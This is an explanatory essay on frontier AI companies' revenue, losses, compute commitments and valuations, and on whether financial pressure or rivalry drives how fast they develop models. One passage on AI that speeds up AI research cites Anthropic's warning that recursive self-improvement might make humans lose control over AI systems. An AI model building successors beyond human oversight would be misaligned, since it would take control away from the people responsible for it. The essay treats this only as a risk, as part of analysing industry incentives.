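# How AI Revenue Affects the Pace of Development and Attitudes to Safety

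## How much do frontier AI companies earn and spend?

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. They sell subscriptions to individuals and workplaces, and they charge businesses that build the models into their own software based on how much they use them. Anthropic took in $41 million in all of 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). A prospectus, or S-1, is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

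Growth of this kind could help or harm AI safety. Every model that customers pay for gives its maker a reason to build the next one quickly. But the income can also fund safety research and testing, and a company that covers its own costs depends less on investors. It is hard to judge which effect is stronger without knowing the companies' finances, which are easy to misread. For example, Anthropic accurately reported both an operating loss of about $1 billion and a net loss of about $104 billion for the same nine months of 2026.

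The largest cost is compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Companies pay to train a model before it earns anything, then pay to run it each time a customer sends a request, so the cost of running it rises with sales, unlike that of most software. Compute accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*.

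### Run-rate revenue and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is the revenue a company books for a period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, for example one month's revenue times 12. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus defines its run rate as usage fees over the past 28 days times 13 (which covers 364 days), plus monthly subscription fees times 12. Under this formula, a company with $1 billion of usage fees in 28 days and $250 million of monthly subscriptions would report a run rate of $16 billion, even if it had been operating for only two months.

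Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $5 billion by August, according to the company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). Later announcements, collected by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), put it at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February 2026, more than $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion in May. The latest figure, from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, is $81 billion at the end of October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier.

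Recognised revenue is much lower than run rate. Anthropic booked $4.585 billion in 2025, about half its year-end run rate. The gap arises because the run rate is based on the pace of sales in the last weeks of December, while the year's revenue also includes January, when sales ran at a ninth of that pace. If sales had climbed in a straight line from a rate of $1 billion a year to $9 billion, revenue for the year would have been $5 billion, the average of the two.

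The distortion is smaller over a single quarter, so multiplying a quarter's revenue by four should give roughly the run rate at the quarter's midpoint. The table compares these estimates with reported run rates. The revenue figures come from the prospectus via the data firm Sacra (2026), with the figure for the last quarter of 2025 calculated by subtraction. The July run rate comes from an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

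| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Times four | Run rate in or near the quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | $8.2 billion | about $9 billion (end of December) |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion (12 February); above $30 billion (6 April) |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | above $47 billion (May) |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | above $65 billion (end of July); about $71 billion (30 September) |

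The second and third quarters of 2026 fit the run rates well. The first fits less well, because sales more than tripled between New Year and early April and most of the quarter's revenue came in its last weeks. Willison recounts that the writer Ed Zitron was extremely sceptical of the $30 billion figure in April. Willison replied in May that Anthropic had given its numbers to investors, that lying to them would be securities fraud, and that a prospectus would expose any made-up figures. The prospectus has since borne out the run rates, which settles the dispute.

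A run rate can still mislead about future revenue, since it multiplies the last month's revenue by twelve as if every month would be the same. Willison repeats an Axios anecdote about a company that forgot to cap its employees' use of Claude and spent half a billion dollars in one month, which would add about $6 billion to the run rate. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint takes these to include rival AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers.

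Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, though it is still fast compared with most industries. Revenue rose about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and about 47% from the second to the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The October run rate suggests that growth is speeding up again, but recognised revenue for the fourth quarter is not yet available.

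### Anthropic's two kinds of loss

A company has an operating loss when the cost of running the business (compute, salaries, marketing) exceeds its revenue. Its net loss also takes into account interest, taxes, and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes. For most companies the two figures are fairly close.

In 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion and its operating loss was about $8.1 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion* (2026). It spent about $2.75 for every dollar of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 it had an operating profit of $974 million, but in the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million because operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion.

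Anthropic attributes the slip mainly to the price of compute. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, and that it bought $5 billion of compute capacity under short-term deals that cost much more than multi-year ones. Nolan also cites $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, which is more than three times the loss. Companies often publish an "adjusted" operating result that leaves out such charges and the cost of paying staff in shares. On that basis, Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second.

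Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion. *Anthropic's guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much*, by Boran, attributes $94.3 billion of this to a revaluation of convertible notes and related instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the company expects to repay in its own shares instead of cash. If an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion, and the share price then triples, the company owes shares worth $3 billion. US accounting rules require Anthropic to keep re-estimating that debt and to record each increase as a loss. In this example, it would record a $2 billion loss without paying out any cash. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, and the paper loss grew accordingly.

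Boran calls the resulting figure "almost useless" as a guide to the state of the business. That is right for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills, because the revaluation uses no cash and the charges stop once the notes turn into shares. The revaluation does reflect a real effect on the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller share of the company because the note holders' claim has become so valuable.

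Despite its net loss, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, compared with the $141.1 billion it had raised from investors by then, according to prospectus figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog, thezvi. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. The Tech Portal reports holdings of $131.8 billion at the end of September, before the November 2026 share sale added to them. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic "has spent very little money". That is true of its past spending, but the company has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $900 billion, nearly all of them for compute in later years.

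### OpenAI

OpenAI has filed for a share sale only confidentially, so outsiders know about its finances from leaks and from documents that investors showed to reporters. Zitron and the *Financial Times* made its 2025 accounts public in June 2026. *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) lists revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Revenue was about three and a half times the 2024 figure of $3.7 billion, but costs rose from $12.48 billion and the operating loss more than doubled from $8.78 billion.

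TechSpot's breakdown helps explain why. The cost of revenue, which is largely the cost of answering users' requests, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion, and sales and marketing rose from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion. Together these roughly equal the year's revenue, so the operating loss is about the same as the rest of OpenAI's spending, including research. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that close to half of the $34 billion went to a single supplier, Microsoft. Published figures for OpenAI's 2025 net loss differ (nearly $39 billion in TechSpot, $60.4 billion in capefearadvisors), which is another reason to rely on the operating loss.

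OpenAI's revenue in 2026 was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. *OpenAI's second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic*, by Jin and Driebusch, reported that Anthropic's sales exceeded OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, and that OpenAI's result disappointed some of its shareholders. OpenAI's growth rebounded to nearly 50% in the third quarter, about the same rate as Anthropic's.

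Reporters have used two measures of OpenAI's operating loss, one that includes pay in shares and an adjusted one that excludes it. Including pay in shares, the loss was $9.3 billion in the first quarter and $12.3 billion in the second, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen*. Only an adjusted figure is public for the third quarter. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Comparing $10.9 billion with $12.3 billion would wrongly suggest that the loss shrank. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting that share-based pay was $2.6 billion, which brings the third-quarter loss to about $13.5 billion.

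| Period | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | −$8.1 billion | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | about −$1.7 billion | $5.7 billion | −$9.3 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $6.7 billion | −$12.3 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $10.0 billion | about −$13.5 billion |

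(The first-quarter figure for Anthropic follows from its nine-month operating loss of $1.26 billion.)

OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third. Anthropic had an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue in the same quarter, which is the closest available comparison, though each company chooses its own adjustments. Part of the difference comes from their customers. Anthropic's growth came largely from Claude Code, a tool for programmers, while OpenAI pays to serve a very large number of people who use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI has also cut the prices of newer models to win business customers, who now bring in more than half of its revenue.

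At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, the operating loss differs from the amount of cash used. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but used only $3.7 billion of cash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). Pay in shares accounts for $2.3 billion of the difference. At the end of March the company held more than $73 billion in cash and securities, up from $40 billion in December. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* (2026) attributes the increase to a large funding round, not to the business itself. OpenAI has projected that its spending will exceed the cash it takes in by a total of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to a September 2026 *Financial Times* report cited in Sacra's profile of OpenAI (2026).

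### Companies that pay for AI from other businesses

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also train AI models, but they already had large, profitable businesses. Google and Meta make their money mainly from advertising, Microsoft from software and cloud computing, and Amazon from retail and cloud computing. The useful figure for these companies is capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Amazon's investment in AI comes to $200 billion, according to a July 2026 headline that the Chinese news site 每经网 ran alongside *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026). That is more than three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the first nine months of the year.

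Adding cloud companies' capital spending to the costs of Anthropic and OpenAI would count some spending twice. When Microsoft builds a data centre and rents it to OpenAI, the building appears in Microsoft's capital spending, and the rent appears in both OpenAI's operating costs and Microsoft's revenue.

Accounting rules also spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which the company uses it, so a company can report healthy profits while its cash runs down. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, reflects that spending sooner. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one of the most profitable companies in the world, but its free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to another headline on 每经网.

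There is much less evidence on what these companies earn from their own frontier models than there is for Anthropic. They publish results for whole lines of business, such as advertising or cloud computing, and a search engine that answers questions with a language model still earns its money from advertisements. xAI is also hard to assess because it has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. The accounts do show that Alphabet can use its advertising income to cover a model's losses for years, whereas OpenAI has to raise the difference from investors and lenders.

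## Why does growing revenue push companies to develop faster?

A company that sells AI models earns most of its money from the newest ones. Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive usage, and therefore revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In one recent quarter, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That share overstates how much revenue depends on new releases. Many customers switch from an old Claude model to its replacement and might have kept paying for the old one, though nobody outside the company knows how many would have.

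Any AI company with competitors needs new models. Growing revenue makes the need more urgent, because companies sign contracts, raise money and plan research expecting the growth to continue.

### Compute bills that do not fall with sales

AI companies have to order compute long before they know how much of it customers will use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years in advance. It does so through purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy compute in later years that often require payment even if the buyer doesn't use it. At 30 September 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, according to the Financial Express. Of this, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so at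 that rate these payments would take all of Anthropic's revenue before it paid any salaries.

The payments rise after the first year. Mint reports that they total $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. Excluding the first year's $69.8 billion, the payments due by then average roughly $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) similarly estimates that the five largest deals would average about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered all the capacity. Anthropic has also made arrangements without fixed amounts, which Mint puts at another $150 billion to $175 billion.

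Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes an earlier version of the prospectus, in which about 80% of a $518 billion total was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it agreed to, it must pay the difference. Its equipment leases involving the chip company Broadcom, worth about $161 billion, bind both sides unless one defaults.

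The contract with SpaceX is much easier to end. Anthropic can end it from 2027 with 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). The contract could cost up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Ending it would save about $37 billion a year, but Anthropic would lose a large part of the compute it plans to use for new models.

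Sales, meanwhile, can change from week to week. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. If third-quarter revenue had been 10% lower, a drop of $1.7 billion, serving costs would have fallen by about $250 million and the operating loss would have grown from $567 million to about $2 billion. With 10% more revenue, Anthropic would have made a profit of nearly $900 million. Fees to companies that resell Claude also vary with sales, which would make both changes slightly smaller. But an unused chip under a fixed contract costs as much as one in use, so serving costs could have fallen by less than $250 million.

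Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must expand revenue rapidly to generate the cash for these commitments. Tom's Hardware calculates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66% of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and serving customers for less than a third. If the split stays the same, most of the compute that Anthropic has ordered will go into developing new models. More sales of existing models would help pay for it, but the company is counting on sales of the new ones.

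### A few months at a premium price

Dean W. Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, argues in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* (quoted in Willison, 2026) that a company recovers a significant fraction of the enormous cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, while it can still charge a premium. Rivals then catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay leaves the company less time to make its money back.

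Ball was objecting to government limits on who may use new models. That same month, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both were off the market for weeks, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic Launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 AI Models*. Ball added that the data-centre boom depends on a worldwide market, since no one would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve a hundred approved companies.

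Ball assumes, without saying so, that rivals keep working while the delayed company waits. A company that would have had the best model for four months loses about a third of its time at the premium price if it releases six weeks late while its rivals stay on schedule. If a rule delays every company by six weeks, the premium period starts later but lasts just as long. Ball's argument is therefore strong against one company waiting alone, but much weaker against all of them waiting together.

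There is good evidence that AI companies' leads over their competitors are short. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Morningstar, an investment research firm, found that the price of processing text with AI had fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released cheap, competitive models within eight days in July 2026. OpenAI cut one of its prices to a fifth that month, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

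The evidence that margins shrink is weaker. PitchBook, a data firm for investors, argues in *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) that a cheaper model that fails more often can cost more per completed task, once the buyer counts the staff time spent on failures. If so, a better model can sell at a premium for longer than Ball suggests. Anthropic's accounts fit this view so far. The share of revenue left after serving costs rose from 12% in the first half of 2025 to 85% a year later. Anthropic also told investors that it had preserved its margins in September while cutting the cost of a typical task by about 40% with Opus 5.5.

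Those figures don't refute Ball, though, because they are averages over all of Anthropic's models. A company that replaces each model before that model's margin shrinks will report a high average. A proper test would need the revenue and costs of a single model from release to retirement, which no frontier AI company publishes.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic has supplier contracts that last up to ten years, but many of its customers can cut their spending at any time. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. In the first nine months of 2026, five customers made up a similar share, and none exceeded 10%. The risk is now more spread out but still large. On average, each of those five would account for 5% of revenue, or about $850 million in the third quarter. Losing that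 much would have more than doubled the quarter's operating loss.

Growth has come mostly from existing customers spending more. The Indian Express reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, so customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who left. Total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times that of a year earlier. If the two measures cover similar periods, customers who were already buying a year ago account for roughly three quarters of today's revenue. Many increased their spending without signing a long contract and can reduce it just as easily.

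On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent there. Developers may have moved their simple, high-volume work to cheap models and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered. If so, the revenue is safe only as long as Claude is noticeably better at hard tasks, and Anthropic has to keep improving it to keep its existing customers.

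Anthropic's recent results show the same pattern. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several Opus versions, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz expected a strong fourth quarter after Opus 5.5 came out in September, and run-rate revenue did rise by $10 billion, or 14%, in October. If that pace continued, it would amount to growth of about 48% a quarter.

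One episode isn't enough to show that the new model caused the rebound. Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and complaints about how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data, which a smarter model wouldn't fix. Anthropic has also said that customers want more than its compute can supply, so extra capacity could raise sales without better models.

### From revenue to compute to the next model

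Companies buy some compute with their revenue, but revenue helps them buy more by attracting investors. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It reported run-rate revenue of more than $47 billion and said it would use the money for safety research and more compute, among other things. The $65 billion was about three times Anthropic's total revenue from 2023 through June 2026.

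The valuation was about 20 times the run rate. If investors kept to that multiple, each extra $1 billion of run-rate revenue would add about $20 billion to Anthropic's value, and the company could raise more money while selling a smaller share of itself. It could then reserve more compute, train a better model, serve more customers and go back to investors with higher revenue.

When growth slows, the cycle reverses. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, which Yeni Şafak links to the third-quarter slowdown and falling prices. Technology shares were falling generally, so Anthropic's results explain only part of the drop. Even so, HeadTopics reported in November that the listing and a private sale alongside it could raise up to $90.4 billion, some of which would go to existing shareholders.

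Some of the money circulates among the same companies. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with compute worth more than $20 billion, according to CNA. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's investors, suppliers and resellers. The International Monetary Fund fears that if AI earns less than expected, share prices will fall, debts will become harder to repay and suppliers will never receive the revenue they were promised, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic's suppliers therefore have their own reasons to want its sales to keep growing.

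Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute also rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Because of that higher return and customer demand it can't meet, the company has a strong reason to order more compute. It has to bid against richer companies for the same chips, and it warns in the prospectus that without enough compute it may be unable to train competitive models.

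### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression towards it. Early chatbots wrote short pieces of code, later agents edited whole files, and today's agents run code and take on hours of work. At a future stage that Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents could build and train models themselves. Anthropic also warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems.

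Closing the loop is also central to Anthropic's commercial plans. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that closing the loop is the core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is Mowshowitz's summary, not the company's wording, and companies list many ways of losing to rivals among their risk factors. But Anthropic made a similar case to investors in a November 2026 video, which Willison (2026) transcribed.

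In the video, the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explains compute multipliers, which are discoveries that let a company train the same model with less compute. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of compute needs only 25. Or the company can use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers also combine, so with two fourfold ones, 100 units could train a model that would have needed 1,600. Brown expects Claude eventually to find multipliers entirely by itself, at an increasing rate.

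If Brown is right, a small lead could grow. The company with the best model would find multipliers sooner, use them to train a better model, and find the next ones sooner still. Delaying a new model would then lose the company a few weeks of sales and also delay everything the model would have helped it discover.

Anthropic has given investors some evidence that this has begun. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that its engineers contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Brown said the Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers months. At OpenAI, too, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August, according to a chart that Willison describes.

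Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI, and research doesn't necessarily speed up in proportion. A 45-fold increase in code could produce a much smaller increase in useful discoveries. Brown was also selling shares, and called the multipliers hard to replicate. Epoch AI's four-month gap suggests that other companies have so far found similar improvements fairly quickly, although that could change if AI systems start doing most of the research.

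A dispute in June 2026 showed how much companies could gain from using their best models for research. Anthropic had quietly made Fable 5 less useful for people trying to build frontier models, on the grounds that recent models could accelerate their own development. It backed down after researchers protested. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that a company sincerely trying to slow recursive self-improvement would stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everyone else have access. Howard doesn't want a slowdown and was making a point about consistency. But a company that followed his suggestion would give up the advantage that Brown described to investors.

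### What a six-week delay costs

Suppose that all of a company's growth depends on its next model, and that releasing the model six weeks late delays all later growth by six weeks. If revenue grows by a fraction *g* each quarter, revenue at any later date is (1 + *g*)^(−6/13) times what it would have been without the delay, because a quarter has 13 weeks. Revenue is therefore about 16% lower at Anthropic's third-quarter growth rate of 47%, and about 4% lower at 10% growth.

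| Growth per quarter | Six-week delay | Twelve-week delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 144% (Anthropic, Q2 2026) | 34% lower | 56% lower |
| 47% (Anthropic, Q3 2026) | 16% lower | 30% lower |
| 10% (illustrative) | 4% lower | 8% lower |

For a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, 16% is about $2.8 billion a quarter and 4% is about $0.7 billion. In the meantime, the company would keep paying for compute. At $69.8 billion a year, that is about $8 billion every six weeks, although the compute would still serve existing customers and support other research.

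The assumption that all growth depends on the next model is extreme. Customers also find new uses for models they already have, and extra compute lets Anthropic serve demand that it currently turns away. If only half the growth depended on the new model, the loss at 47% growth would be about half as large. The loss would also shrink if customers who had been waiting for the model bought heavily once it arrived. The loss could exceed 16% if some of them signed up with a rival and stayed.

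As the example shows, the cost of a delay depends on a company's growth rate as well as its size. With each week of delay, a company growing at 47% a quarter gives up about four times as large a share of its later revenue as one growing at 10%. Slower growth should therefore make waiting cheaper, but it also makes fixed compute bills harder to pay, so a company whose growth has slowed may feel less able to afford a delay.

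### Do profit and cash reserves loosen the pressure?

A rich company can afford to delay development. At the end of June 2026, only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of the year. Its reserves at the end of September would cover its compute commitments for the next twelve months almost twice over, even with no sales. The $2.8 billion a quarter in the example is about 2% of those reserves, so a delay of a few weeks would not threaten the company's survival. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

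The later commitments average $117 billion a year, which would use up the reserves in little more than 13 months. Understanding AI concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has agreed to spend. If growth continues, the company will manage easily, but if demand for products such as Claude Code is near saturation, it could struggle. Anthropic's cash lets it postpone a release, but it still needs much higher revenue within a few years.

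The reserves also depend on past growth. Anthropic attributes its strong balance sheet to rapid revenue growth and better use of compute, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Investors supplied most of the cash because they expected the growth to continue.

OpenAI is under more financial strain than Anthropic, so it should be in the greater hurry if strain is the main reason for haste. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, against Anthropic's $0.6 billion. It had made $1.4 trillion of commitments by December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). That equals about 35 years of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter pace, while Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of its own. The comparison is rough, because the OpenAI figure is older and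 the terms of its contracts are not public. As of December 2025, OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, when Anthropic expected to make a profit.

Even a company with very large losses can hold back a model. OpenAI called off the planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, according to reports in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* cited by Dagens PS. Anthropic, in a much stronger financial position, had released Opus 5.5 only days earlier. These two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI could wait more comfortably because GPT-6 Astra was already selling well.

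### Revenue, losses or rivals?

In late 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 won over users, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The company paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents, according to Asianet Newsable. If OpenAI had been responding mainly to its losses, it would have kept working on advertising and shopping tools, which were ways to earn money from the users it already had.

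Companies that don't need the income from AI are also developing it quickly. Google can fund Gemini from advertising. PitchBook judges that Meta sells its Muse Spark model near or below cost to make AI models a cheap commodity, in a market where Meta doesn't need to profit. In the same analysis, PitchBook puts the losses of xAI's part of SpaceX at more than $6 billion a year, yet xAI keeps releasing models. These companies' finances differ widely, but they all face rivals who release strong models every few months.

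Anthropic believed it had to develop quickly before it had much revenue, so that belief can't have come from high revenue. In early 2023, the year it earned $41 million, it told investors it needed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It argued that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, according to CentralPointNews' *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. That prediction looks wrong so far, since no company has kept the lead for long.

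Rivalry is therefore the best-supported explanation of why companies hurry. Revenue growth adds to the pressure by giving a company more to lose if it falls behind, and it also provides the money to go faster. A company with $41 million of sales could not have signed contracts worth $895 billion. Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with competitors who don't adopt similar ones.

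If the pressure to develop faster comes mainly from rivals, a delay that applied to every company would hurt each of them much less than delaying alone. No company would fall behind the others, and customers would have no better model to switch to. However, companies would still have to pay their compute bills on schedule, so those with large commitments and little cash would struggle to sustain even a shared delay for long.

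## How much pressure comes from investors and employees who own shares?

Rivals and compute bills would push a frontier AI company to hurry even without shareholders. Shareholders add to that pressure because they paid a price based on expected growth. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to staff, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

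### The growth built into a share price

A rough calculation shows how much Anthropic must grow to justify such a price. Suppose shareholders want to earn 10% a year for five years without dividends, and that by then the company is mature, keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, and is valued at 25 times that profit. If *V* is today's valuation, annual revenue in five years must be *V* × 1.1⁵ ÷ (25 × 0.25), or about 0.26 × *V*.

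The table applies this to three valuations. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the figure circulating months before the sale was $2 trillion, and that some on Wall Street suggested $1.1 trillion when technology shares reached their lowest point in the autumn.

| Valuation | Annual revenue needed in five years | Growth needed each year |
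| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 trillion | $515 billion | 50% |
| $1.5 trillion | $387 billion | 42% |
| $1.1 trillion | $283 billion | 33% |

If revenue grew by 20% a year instead, it would reach about $170 billion, and Anthropic would be worth about $1.06 trillion. An investor who bought at a $1.5 trillion valuation would have lost nearly 30%, even though revenue had more than doubled. The result depends heavily on the assumed profit margin. A company that kept half its revenue as profit would need only half as much revenue to be worth the same.

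Managers feel this demand whenever they need more money, because a lower valuation means selling more of the company to raise the same sum. Employees paid in shares have the same interest in a high valuation. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy up to a fifth of the shares of longer-serving employees at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. By May 2026, investors valued the company at nearly 16 times as much, though each share rose by less because Anthropic had issued new ones. An early employee could lose half of that gain and still be rich, but someone who joined in autumn 2026 with shares granted near the listing price has no earlier gain to offset a fall.

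Anthropic used to negotiate a valuation with investors every few months. Now that it is publicly traded, it has a price every trading day and must publish results every quarter. Public investors won't necessarily ask for faster development, though. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that their scrutiny will end subsidised usage. The resulting higher prices would slow the growth in use. Shareholders who want profits soon might also object to research on new models, which takes up most of Anthropic's compute.

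Employees with shares have helped to reverse a decision by a safety-minded board. OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that they reinstated him five days later under pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity. The episode shows how much power employees have if they threaten to leave together. It is weaker evidence that their shares motivated them, since many were loyal to Altman and the board had barely explained its decision.

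Owning shares doesn't stop employees from worrying about safety. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a republished Axios report, describes widespread concern among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that internal models are advancing too fast to be safely released or trained further.

### Do investors insist on profit above all?

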